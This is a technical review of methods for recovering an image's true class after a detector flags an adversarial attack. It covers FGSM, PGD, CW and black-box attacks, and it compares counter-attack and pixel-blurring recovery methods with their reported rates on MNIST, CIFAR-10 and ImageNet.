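# Recovering the true class of an image after an adversarial attack has been detected

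## Adversarial attacks, detectors and the need for a corrected answer

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier assign it the wrong class. Most of the research concerns images, where the change is often too slight for a person to see. Many detectors can flag an attacked image, but a flag only means that the classifier's answer is probably wrong and doesn't identify the right one. Class recovery is the attempt to identify either the image's true class or the class the classifier gave it before the attack. Papers also call this retrieval, reversal, correction or rectification.

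### From an image to a class

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, takes in pixel values and computes a score, or logit, for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

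A classifier that distinguishes three road signs might compute a score of 5 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 2 for "speed limit". The softmax converts these scores into probabilities of about 71% for "stop", 26% for "yield" and under 4% for "speed limit", so the classifier predicts "stop".

Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The images that the classifier labels "stop" fill one region of that space, and those it labels "yield" fill another. A decision boundary is the surface between two such regions, where the two classes tie for the highest score. An attack moves an image across one of these boundaries.

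How far the image has to move to change class depends on the gaps between the scores and on how fast those gaps close. For a classifier whose scores are linear in the pixels, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the distance to each boundary as the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. That length is the rate at which the gap closes when the image moves in the most effective direction. In the road-sign case, suppose the length is 2 for "yield" and 10 for "speed limit". The boundary with "yield" is then at distance 1/2 = 0.5, and the boundary with "speed limit" is at 3/10 = 0.3. The smallest attack therefore turns the stop sign into a speed limit, although "yield" had the second-highest score.

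The distances are small in practice, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker shifts each of *n* pixel values by ε in the direction that helps the attack, and the weights have average magnitude *m*, a linear score moves by ε*mn*. With 10,000 pixel values, weights of about 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the score moves by 10, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size moves the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

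### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, applies this idea in one step. It computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows how the error would change with each pixel, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shifts of a quarter of the brightness range gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. In a well-known example, a smaller shift, invisible to the eye, made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence.

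The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point near the image, and many papers treat the two as one attack. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, then recomputes and repeats until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2% to cross the boundary. On GoogLeNet, a network that sorts ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's magnitude, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

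The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), treats the search for an adversarial image as an optimisation problem. It minimises the distance from the original image plus a penalty that stays positive while any other class outscores the attacker's target class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the objective as ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *c*·*f*(*x*′, *t*), where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the attacked image, *t* the target class and *f* the penalty. A search over *c* then finds the closest image classified as *t*. Another parameter, κ, sets the margin by which the target class must outscore the others. At κ = 0, the attacked image is so close to the decision boundary that any further slight change may undo the attack, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).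 Several recovery methods rely on this fragility.

All of these attacks need the network's gradients, so the attacker has to know its internals. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes three black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs. LocalSearch uses the output probabilities. It alters a few pixels at a time, keeps whichever version most lowers the probability of the original label, and stops when the label flips. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only the label. They start from an image the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original along the decision boundary. HopSkipJump usually finishes close to the boundary, while LocalSearch tends to leave the image far beyond it because it has no step that brings the image back.

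An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class that the attacker has picked. Targeted attacks need larger changes to the image, especially when the classifier gave the target a low probability before the attack. They can also make the true class harder to recover, since a target picked at random has no connection with it.

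### What a detector does, and what happens next

A detector takes the same input as the classifier and labels it as attacked or not. Some detectors use values from inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) reports that normal ImageNet images had on average about one class with a raw score above 20, while only 1% of attacked images had any. This difference was not visible after the softmax, because the other scores in attacked images had dropped even further, which gave the wrong class a higher probability than the right class gets in a normal image. Li and Li's detector uses similar statistics from the early layers. Other detectors attack the input again and count the steps until the label changes, since an image already pushed across a boundary should flip sooner than a normal one.

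Detection has kept improving since. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on PGD images alone and found that it still separated clean from attacked images well under four other attacks, including CW. Attackers who know about a detector pose a separate problem. Li and Li abandoned an earlier version of their detector, which distinguished clean from attacked images with more than 99% accuracy, because an attacker who knew about it could erase the traces it relied on.

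When a detector flags an image as adversarial, the simplest response is to refuse to classify it. This is fine for many uses; a face-recognition login, for example, can ask for another photo. Li and Li's rule is to abstain when the loss from giving no answer is lower than the expected loss from answering. If the image is certainly adversarial and the system can only guess among ten classes, it will be wrong nine times in ten, so abstaining is better unless giving no answer is almost as bad as giving a wrong one. A recovery method lowers that error rate, which makes answering worthwhile in more cases.

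Road signs are the standard example of a case where rejecting an image without classifying it is dangerous. Morimoto and colleagues imagine an attacker who has tampered with a stop sign. If the car detects the attack and discards the image, it drives through the junction. If it instead brakes whenever it detects an attack, it will also brake at a tampered speed-limit sign, perhaps with traffic close behind. The safe action depends on the sign's true class, which the detector does not provide.

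The usual fallbacks do not remove the need for a corrected answer. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of runtime monitors, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Kao, Chen and colleagues add in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* that a car can neither discard the image nor wait for a slow correction.

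It is less clear how urgent the danger is for cars on sale today. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published sign attacks on commercial systems. Some succeeded every time against a particular function, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems store signs they have already recognised. The road-sign argument is better read as an explanation of why some systems need an answer than as a forecast of accidents.

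*Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) describes a workflow that classifies an image, detects whether it has been attacked and, if so, recovers a prediction as close as possible to the one before the attack. Most recovery experiments test only the last step, using only images known to have been attacked. They therefore assume a perfect detector, an assumption that Kao and colleagues state explicitly.

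The assumption that the detector is always right is generous. Li and Li's detector was right about 91% of the time on one network and 83% on another. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are attacked and that a detector misjudges 10% of the attacked images and 10% of the clean ones. It flags 90 attacked images and 990 clean ones. A recovery step that treats every flagged image as attacked will then change the labels of 990 clean images, most of which the classifier had probably got right.

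### Three classes for one image

*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "the right answer". The true class is the correct human label, while the original class is the one the classifier gave before the attack. The adversarial class is the wrong one the classifier gives after the attack.

An image's true, original and adversarial classes can all differ. Suppose someone writes a sloppy 4 (the true class), the classifier reads it as a 9 (the original class), and an attack then makes the classifier read it as a 7 (the adversarial class). A method that answers "9" has undone the attack but still has the wrong digit. Anyone reporting a recovery rate, the share of attacked images for which a method names the correct class, therefore needs to specify whether "correct" means the true class or the original class.

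The distinction between the original class and the true class hardly matters when the classifier is accurate. Li and colleagues used a digit classifier that was right 97.35% of the time, so the two classes differed for only 2.65% of the images. On Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories, their best network was right only 54.25% of the time, so the classes differed for almost half of the images. Many other experiments avoid the issue by using only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, as Morimoto and colleagues did.

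If the classifier already mislabels an image, an attack can sometimes change the label to the correct one. A defender who rules out the label given after the attack would then rule out the true class. In Li and colleagues' test, 1.40% of the attacked digits were given their correct label after the attack. On Places365, with an untargeted FGSM attack on the same best network, the share was 16.72%.

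Ruling out the adversarial class is still the natural first step, and it gives a baseline for every recovery rate. With *K* classes and the adversarial class excluded, a random guess picks the original class 1/(*K* − 1) of the time, which is 11.1% for ten classes, 0.27% for the 365 scene classes and 0.1% for ImageNet's 1,000. The chance of picking the true class is slightly lower, because the exclusion sometimes removes it. A recovery rate of 40% is therefore modest on digits but would be remarkable on ImageNet.

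### Early corrections

The first methods tried to clean the image and classify it again. Li and Li used ImageNet photographs attacked with L-BFGS, an optimisation method and forerunner of CW. After detection, they applied a 3×3 average filter, which replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its eight neighbours. Averaging partly cancelled out the upward and downward shifts the attack had added, and accuracy on the flagged images rose from almost 0% to 73.0%.

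That figure is top-five accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the classifier's top five guesses. The unattacked images scored 86.5% on the same measure, so the filter recovered most of the lost accuracy. A wider 5×5 filter did worse, at 68.0%, presumably because it blurs away more of the picture. An earlier technique, foveation, which classifies a crop around the object, had reached 82.6%, but it had no detector and relied on knowing which images were adversarial.

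A later paper, *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises* (2017), reports a 100% recovery rate for the original class under FGSM, CW and a third attack, but only on the 60% of test images for which an earlier stage of the method had worked properly, which leaves out the hard part of the problem. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses a network to estimate the change the attack added, then subtracts it from the image.

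In 2022, Kao and colleagues used explanation techniques to find the pixels that most supported the adversarial class and blurred them. The better variant of their method, combined with JPEG compression, recovered the true class for 88% to 97% of attacked MNIST digits, depending on the attack, and for 42% to 94% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

JPEG compression, a common way to clean an image, was one of the comparison methods. Used alone on MNIST, it recovered the true class less often than a random guess among the other nine digits (11.1%) for five of the seven attacks, and it never recovered the true class for CW. The classifier still chooses among all ten classes when it receives the cleaned image, so it can return the adversarial class again.

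## Excluding the predicted class and counter-attacking towards every other class

*Class Retrieval of Detected Adversarial Attacks* (Jalal Al-Afandi and András Horváth, 2021) presents a method for finding the true class of an image flagged as adversarial. The method excludes the class the classifier predicted, then attacks the image again, once towards each remaining class, to see which it reaches most easily. These attacks by the defender are called counter-attacks. The paper is the longer, journal version of a workshop paper, *Class Retrieval of Adversarial Attacks*. A survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes two methods for changing a classifier's answer after an attack, including this one.

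### The algorithm

The method needs the flagged image, the class the classifier gives it, and the network's gradients, which a defender can normally compute. It has five steps:

1. Set the loss of the adversarial class to infinity, so that this class can never have the lowest loss.
2. Pick another class, *k*, and run a short targeted attack on the flagged image with *k* as the target. Al-Afandi and Horváth use PGD, or PGD with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. Three steps are enough.
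3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of the resulting image for class *k*. This is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier now gives to *k*. The loss is 0 if the classifier is certain of *k* and grows as the probability falls.
4. Go back to the flagged image and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other remaining class.
5. Answer with the class that has the lowest loss.

Suppose a classifier has four classes of road sign, and an attacker has made it label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The numbers below are invented.

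| Class | Probability in the flagged image | Probability after a counter-attack towards this class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (adversarial class) | 81% | none run | ∞ |
| Yield | 11% | 59% | 0.53 |
| Stop | 7% | 92% | 0.08 |
| No entry | 1% | 9% | 2.41 |

"Stop" has the lowest loss, so the method returns "stop". A simpler rule, picking the class with the second-highest probability in the flagged image, would have returned "yield". Without the exclusion in step 1, "speed limit" would be chosen nearly every time, because its probability is already 81% and a counter-attack towards it can only raise that.

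Let *L* be the loss for class *k* in the flagged image, and suppose one counter-attack step shifts every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that lowers this loss. The new loss is roughly *L* − α‖∇*L*‖₁, where ‖∇*L*‖₁ sums how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. The first term alone ranks the classes by their probability in the flagged image, as the simpler rule does. The counter-attack adds the second term, which favours classes whose probability rises quickly as the pixels change. Al-Afandi and Horváth report in the journal version that steps after the first did not change the results, so this one-step approximation may be close to what the method does in practice.

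### The nearest-class hypothesis

The images of one class occupy a small, curved part of the space of all possible images, which Al-Afandi and Horváth call the manifold of that class. Their method relies on the hypothesis that an attacked image lies closer to the manifold of its original class than to that of any other class. They argue that the image still contains most of the features of its original class, and that the attack has left it at the edge of that class's region. A few steps towards the original class should therefore give a lower loss than the same number of steps towards any other.

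Their evidence is a plot made with UMAP, a technique that flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. They took 100 handwritten 7s, used PGD to make the classifier label them as 3s, and plotted them as an eleventh class alongside the ten original digit classes. They take the plot as confirmation that the attacked 7s can return to the 7s more easily than they can move to any other digit. Plots for other digits looked much the same.

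This is weak support because the caption describes a projection of the digits themselves, and an image that still looks like a 7 will land near the other 7s however the classifier labels it. The method depends on a more specific property, that the classifier's loss falls furthest in the direction of the original class. The recovery rate tests this directly, since in every failure some third class ended up with a lower loss than the original one.

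Attacked images also may not always lie close to the decision boundary. PGD normally runs for a set number of steps and doesn't stop when the label changes, so it can carry an image well past the boundary. Targeted attacks are a further problem because the attacker's chosen class may not border the original class. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) found that a single untargeted counter-attack returned CIFAR-10 images to their original class 99.94% of the time when the first attack was untargeted, and 73.32% of the time when it was targeted.

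### Two versions, two sets of results

Both versions of the study ran every combination of attack and counter-attack on 1,000 successfully attacked images and averaged the results. The workshop paper used four attacks: PGD, PGD with momentum, DeepFool, and an adversarial patch, which can change pixels without limit. The journal version dropped the patch and added two variants of PGD with different loss functions. On ImageNet, both versions left out at least one attack. The journal version left out DeepFool, which cannot target a chosen class.

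| Version and dataset | Network | Largest change per pixel | Attack steps | Original class recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, MNIST | AlexNet | 0.8 | 1,000 | 88% or 94% |
| Workshop, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 0.3 | 11 | 53% |
| Workshop, ten ImageNet classes | Inception v3 | – | 6 | 62% |
| Journal, MNIST | AlexNet | 0.2 | 10 | 72% |
| Journal, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 5 | 65% |
| Journal, ten ImageNet classes | Inception | – | – | 65% |

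The workshop paper reports 88% for MNIST in its abstract and conclusion but 94% in the section that describes the experiment, and it doesn't explain the difference. Every result in the table is at least four times the 11.1% expected from a random guess, and the best is more than eight times that.

The journal version used much smaller changes to the images than the workshop paper, closer to what people usually mean by an adversarial attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the workshop paper's change of 0.8 can turn a black pixel light grey, and its change of 0.3 is about ten times the limit of 8/255 that is common in tests on CIFAR-10. The journal version's recovery rate was lower on MNIST but higher on CIFAR-10. The mix of attacks also changed, as did the network on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the size of the attack. The journal figures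 are the better ones to cite, and Al-Afandi relied on them in the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Increasing the robustness of deep neural networks against adversarial attacks* (2022). He calls the method a baseline there and puts its average accuracy at 68% in one place and 67% in another. The mean of the three journal rates is 67.3%.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, and neither version compares the method with the simpler rule of choosing the second-highest class. It is therefore unclear how much of the 65% or 72% comes from the counter-attacks and how much was already visible in the classifier's probabilities. The range of attacks is also narrow, since most are closely related to PGD, which is also the counter-attack, and neither version tests CW or any black-box attack. Neither version distinguishes the original class from the true class when counting successes.

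Al-Afandi and Horváth say they assume a perfect detector. They expect false alarms to lower the success rate only slightly in practice. This seems optimistic, because an imperfect detector can flag many clean images.

### Earlier reversals

Al-Afandi and Horváth call recovering the original class "an uncharted concept", but Worzyk and Kramer had explored it in *Properties of adv−1* (2018), three years before the journal version of Al-Afandi and Horváth's paper. Worzyk and Kramer attacked adversarial images a second time, counted how many returned to their true class, and called the resulting images "adversarials of adversarials". The workshop version of Al-Afandi and Horváth's paper does not cite Worzyk and Kramer.

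Worzyk and Kramer started from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, made 1,000 adversarial images with each of five attacks, and attacked each of these again with all five. They checked which class the classifier assigned after the second attack, without excluding the adversarial class or looping over the remaining ones. FGSM worked best as the second attack. Averaged over the first attacks, it returned 72.4% of images to their true class on MNIST, 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and 39.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is the most striking because the network was choosing among all 1,000 classes.

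The averages hide a large difference between the first attacks:

| First attack | Returned on MNIST | Returned on CIFAR-10 | Returned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 72.8% | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| BIM | 15.5% | 0.26% | 0.91% |

These rates are averages over all the second attacks. With the best second attack, more than 96% of CW images returned to their true class on every dataset. The gap probably arises because CW leaves the image right beside the boundary, while BIM can push it deep into the adversarial class, where the nearest boundary may lead to a different class from the true one.

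Al-Afandi and Horváth's 65% on CIFAR-10 is far higher than the 0.26% that Worzyk and Kramer found for BIM. The attacks were similar, since BIM is nearly the same as PGD, and PGD and its variants make up most of Al-Afandi and Horváth's tests. However, the two studies used different networks and attack settings, and neither ran both methods on the same images. Trying every class separately may well be a big advance, since it can find the original class even when another class is closer to the attacked image.

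A closer predecessor comes from speech recognition. In *Adversarials−1 in Speech Recognition*, Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer (2020) worked with recordings of ten spoken commands, such as "left" and "stop". They counter-attacked each recording towards every possible word, because the existing attacks on audio all required a target and couldn't just push a recording over the nearest decision boundary. They ran the attack, which had a random element, ten times per word and measured how much each run changed the recording. A separate classifier, trained on such measurements, then predicted the original word.

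When the counter-attack targeted the word that was really spoken, most of the guesses were that word. For example, when recordings of "left" were counter-attacked towards "left", 94.8% of the guesses were "left". When the counter-attack targeted a different word, the guesses were spread roughly evenly over all ten words. A majority vote over all the guesses therefore tends to recover the original word, and it did so for 67.6% of attacked recordings. These guesses came from a nearest-neighbour method, which compares each measurement with similar ones from training. Using a decision tree instead reduced this to 33.6%. Unlike Al-Afandi and Horváth's method, this one needs a training set of earlier attacks and counter-attacks.

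### What happens with more classes

The method runs one counter-attack for every class except the adversarial one. At three steps per counter-attack, each image needs 27 gradient computations with ten classes and 2,997 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A counter-attack that only pushes the image away from the adversarial class, such as the one Morimoto and colleagues use, doesn't need to loop over the classes.

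Because of the computation required, Al-Afandi and Horváth did not test the method on all of ImageNet. For every 100 attacks, they drew ten new classes at random and aimed both the attacks and the counter-attacks only at those ten. The network could still output any of its 1,000 classes, but the defender knew that the true class was one of the ten. Ten randomly drawn classes are also likely to be quite different from one another, whereas the full set includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. The 65% on ImageNet therefore applies to large photographs in a ten-class problem and should not be taken as the rate on the full dataset.

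They tested the effect of the number of classes by training classifiers on random subsets of four to ten CIFAR-10 classes and trying to recover the true classes of 10,000 attacked images with each. They judged that the method still worked well at the upper end of this range. They expected its accuracy to drop with a very large number of classes, but argued that most practical applications use only a few. Part of any such drop is due to chance, since the accuracy of a random guess after excluding the predicted class falls from 33.3% with four classes to 11.1% with ten.

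A rough calculation suggests that the recovery rate could fall sharply as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, excluding the predicted class leaves the original class and eight wrong ones. If each wrong class had an independent 5% chance of ending with a lower loss than the original, the method would recover about 66% of images (0.95⁸), close to the rates in the journal version. With 100 classes, there would be 98 wrong ones, and the same 5% chance would give a recovery rate below 1%. The real drop should be much smaller, because most of the added classes would look nothing like the image and would almost never end with a lower loss. Neither version measures how large the drop is.

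No independent replication seems to have appeared. The closest work is TETRA, a later method from *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation* (Blau, Ganz et al., 2023), which does not cite Al-Afandi and Horváth. TETRA also runs one targeted attack towards each class, but where Al-Afandi and Horváth fix the number of steps and compare the losses, TETRA changes the image until it resembles the target class, penalising the size of the change, and picks the class that needed the smallest change. It has no detector, so it treats clean and attacked images alike and excludes no class.

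TETRA also relies on adversarially trained classifiers, which are trained on attacked images with the correct labels. Changing an image so that such a classifier assigns it to a target class tends to add visible features of that class, so the size of the change gives some evidence of what the image shows. Blau and colleagues report that the method needs this property. If so, this may help explain why counter-attacks on ordinary classifiers, like the ones Al-Afandi and Horváth used, leave a third of CIFAR-10 images unrecovered.

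On CIFAR-10, TETRA raised one such classifier's accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks from 29.0% to 51.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.8% to 87.4%. These accuracies cover the whole test set, including images on which the attack failed, so they are not comparable with recovery rates. The gain under attack still shows that the one-attack-per-class design works when other researchers implement it.

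Running TETRA on all 1,000 ImageNet classes was also infeasible, so Blau and colleagues tried only the classes that the classifier ranked highest. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a shortlist of ten cut the computation to a tenth and slightly raised one classifier's accuracy under attack, from 37.6% to 38.7%. On ImageNet, a shortlist of twenty made the method 50 times faster and raised another classifier's accuracy under attack from 30.9% to 45.8%.

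The same shortcut would work for Al-Afandi and Horváth's method, which could counter-attack towards the twenty most probable remaining classes instead of all 999. But the method could then recover the true class only if it was on this shortlist. On one of Blau and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, the true class was among the top twenty for only about 60% of attacked images. An attacker can also try to push the true class off the shortlist. Blau and colleagues built such an attack, which lowered their method's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

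## Counter-attacking once, until the label changes

Running one counter-attack per class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Morimoto and colleagues run only one. They push the flagged image away from its adversarial class, without aiming at any other class, until the label changes, and take the new label as their estimate of the true class. Because the label has to change, the estimate is never the adversarial class.

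They tried three attacks as the counter-attack. The FGSM version computes the gradient once, then lengthens the step in up to 1,000 small increments until the classifier outputs a new label. The BIM version takes up to ten steps and recomputes the gradient at each. The DeepFool version takes up to 100 steps towards the nearest class boundary. None of them needs training data or knowledge of the original attack. On ImageNet, the FGSM version needs one gradient computation per image, compared with 2,997 for the one-per-class loop, although it may have to run the classifier many times to find the right step length.

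### Why the first new label tends to be the original class

Suppose only two classes matter, the original class *o* and the adversarial class *a*, and their scores are linear in the pixels. The gap between the scores is then *g*(*x*) = *s*ₐ(*x*) − *s*ₒ(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. It is negative where the classifier predicts *o*, positive where it predicts *a*, and zero on the boundary.

1. The clean image has a gap of −*m*. The gap rises fastest in the direction of *w*, by ‖*w*‖ per unit of distance, so the boundary is *m*/‖*w*‖ away.
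2. An efficient attack moves the image in that direction and stops just past the boundary, where the gap has a small positive value η. The attack has length (*m* + η)/‖*w*‖.
3. The defender knows neither the clean image nor *m*, but can compute the direction in which the gap falls fastest from the attacked image. This is −*w*, exactly opposite to the attack.
4. Moving slightly more than η/‖*w*‖ in that direction takes the image back across the boundary, and the classifier answers *o* again.

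The counter-attack therefore retraces only the last part of the attack, about η/(*m* + η) of its length. With *m* = 5 and η = 0.1, that is 2%.

With more than two classes, the counter-attack follows the gradient of the adversarial class's loss, −ln *p*ₐ. For a softmax classifier, this gradient is Σ *p*ₖ(∇*s*ₖ − ∇*s*ₐ), summed over all the other classes *k*. Each term points towards one other class, weighted by that class's current probability. Just past the boundary with the original class, the original and adversarial classes have nearly equal probabilities. If the remaining classes have probabilities near zero, only the term for the original class matters, and the counter-attack moves directly towards that class.

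The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The attack stopped just past the boundary with the original class.
- All the other classes have low scores at that point.
- The classifier is roughly linear over the short distance involved.
- The image really is adversarial.

Morimoto and colleagues point out that the direction doesn't have to be exact, as long as it leads into the original class's region. They expect recovery to get harder the further an image departs from these conditions.

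### Results for untargeted attacks

For each combination of dataset and attack, Morimoto and colleagues took 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The original class is therefore also the true class in these tests. Of their seven attacks, only JSMA has not yet been described in this report. It uses gradients to find the most influential pixels and changes them one after another. The table gives the recovery rates with FGSM as the counter-attack.

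| First attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| BIM | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CW | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The ImageNet column is remarkable because the classifier was choosing among all 1,000 classes, where a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. The choice of counter-attack changed the rate by less than one percentage point, except for MNIST images attacked with DeepFool, where using DeepFool again as the counter-attack lowered the rate to 94.4%.

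The counter-attacks were tiny, as the derivation predicts. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool attack moved an image by 0.196 on average (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and the DeepFool counter-attack moved it by 0.003, or 1.5% as far. DeepFool deliberately overshoots the boundary by 2%, so 1.5% is close to what the linear approximation would give.

The total size of an attack mattered much less than how far past the boundary it ended. HopSkipJump changed ImageNet photographs about 100 times as much as BIM did, but it ended so close to the boundary that a BIM counter-attack of 0.0001 was enough on average, and every image was recoverable. On each dataset, the attack with the lowest recovery rate was also one of the two that needed the longest BIM counter-attacks. On CIFAR-10, that attack was LocalSearch.

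Morimoto and colleagues also measured whether the counter-attack retraces the attack, using the cosine similarity between the counter-attack and the exact reverse of the attack. The similarity is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. For CW images on CIFAR-10, a DeepFool counter-attack scored 0.978, so it almost exactly reversed the attack. The similarity was at most 0.008 for LocalSearch images on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.011 for HopSkipJump images on ImageNet. In these last two cases, the counter-attack left the adversarial region by a very different route but still usually reached the original class.

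A small pocket of the adversarial class that juts into the original class's region may explain this better than a flat boundary between the two, because most short paths out of the pocket would lead to the original class. Results with random noise support this. Near a flat boundary, random noise should return an image to its original class about half the time. When Morimoto and colleagues took the most common label among 25 noisy copies of each image, the best noise level recovered 98.8% of BIM images on ImageNet and 99.9% of CW images on MNIST. LocalSearch images were again the exception, with at most 42% recovered on any dataset.

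The method also needs almost no tuning. Changing the FGSM counter-attack's maximum size from 0.01 to 10 left the CIFAR-10 rates nearly unchanged. At 0.001, the rate for LocalSearch images fell from 91.1% to 76.2%, presumably because some of them were too far from the boundary for such a small counter-attack to reach.

The method is not specific to images, so Morimoto and colleagues also tested it on speech. They used a neural network that recognises ten spoken commands, with 100 attacked recordings per command. LocalSearch succeeded on only 0.3% of recordings, so they used only the five gradient-based attacks. The method recovered the true class of 97.9% of recordings after FGSM and at least 99.6% after the other four. Worzyk, Niewerth and Kramer recovered only 67.6% on ten spoken commands, but their attacks were targeted, which makes recovery harder.

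### Targeted attacks

To test targeted attacks, Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by the probability the classifier gave them for the clean image. The true class ranks first. They then aimed attacks at the second-, third-, fourth- and fifth-ranked classes. The counter-attack stayed the same, since the defender doesn't know which class to aim for. These are the recovery rates with FGSM as the counter-attack:

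| First attack | CIFAR-10, second-ranked target | CIFAR-10, fifth-ranked target | ImageNet, second-ranked target | ImageNet, fifth-ranked target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.7% | 12.2% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| CW | 99.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 76.7% | 99.7% | 85.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 86.3% | 72.8% | 51.7% |

Targeting the second-ranked class is close to an untargeted attack, because that class is often the nearest one. Recovery rates fall for lower-ranked targets, and they fall sharply for FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the method recovered 27.0% of FGSM images when the target was the third-ranked class and 12.2% when it was the fifth-ranked class, barely better than the 11.1% expected from a random guess.

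FGSM does so much damage because it moves in a straight line. On CIFAR-10, it had to change the image almost nine times as much to reach the fifth-ranked class as to reach the second-ranked class. For BIM, which adjusts its direction at every step, the ratio was less than two.

The recovery fails in two ways. In the first case, the region of a third class lies between the adversarial class and the original class. The counter-attack enters the third class first, and because the label has changed, the method stops with a wrong answer. In the second case, the adversarial and original classes share a boundary, but the counter-attack moves in the wrong direction and crosses into another class.

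The weighted sum in the derivation shows how the second failure can arise. Suppose the attacked image has a probability of 55% for the adversarial class, 40% for a third class and 5% for the original class. The direction towards the third class then gets eight times the weight of the direction towards the original class. A targeted attack can easily produce such an image, since it raises the score of a class that may have little in common with the original class.

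Morimoto and colleagues illustrate each failure with one CIFAR-10 image in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional projection similar to UMAP. The plots make the two failures plausible, but t-SNE distances are unreliable, and they don't report how often each failure occurs.

The tests stop at the fifth-ranked class, but a real attacker can choose any class, and ImageNet has 995 ranked lower. The rates were still falling at rank five for nearly every attack, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic for an attacker who picks a target at random.

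### Blurring the pixels that support the adversarial class

Kao and colleagues also weaken the adversarial class until another class overtakes it, but they do so by blurring or deleting the pixels that an explanation method identifies as most supportive of that class.

Kao and colleagues' first version uses Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. They delete a random share of the pixels in the hottest areas, or replace them with blurred ones, repeat this several times and work out a final label from the results. This performed poorly on CIFAR-10, recovering the true class for between 14% and 57% of images, depending on the attack and the variant. A denoising autoencoder (a network trained to clean up images) did better against every attack. They found that the best size of area and the best share of pixels to alter differed from image to image,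 so no single setting worked well.

The second version, based on a method called iGOS, works on individual pixels. It gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1 and uses these weights to mix the attacked image with a blurred copy of itself. A weight of 1 keeps the pixel, and a weight of 0 replaces it with its blurred version. An optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the classifier's output for the adversarial class. Kao and colleagues wanted to pick out single pixels, so they dropped the two penalty terms that kept the altered area small and smooth in the original iGOS. They also stop the optimiser once the probability of the adversarial class has fallen far enough, since too many rounds destroy features of the true class.

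On photographs from 15 ImageNet classes, this version recovered the true class for 50% to 87% of images, and for 73% to 98% with JPEG compression added.

Morimoto and colleagues compared their results with the best iGOS figures on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The gap was widest for FGSM on CIFAR-10 (99.0% against 58.1%) and narrowest for CW on MNIST (100% against 97.2%). They took the iGOS figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so the test images and trained networks differ. That makes small gaps meaningless, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points.

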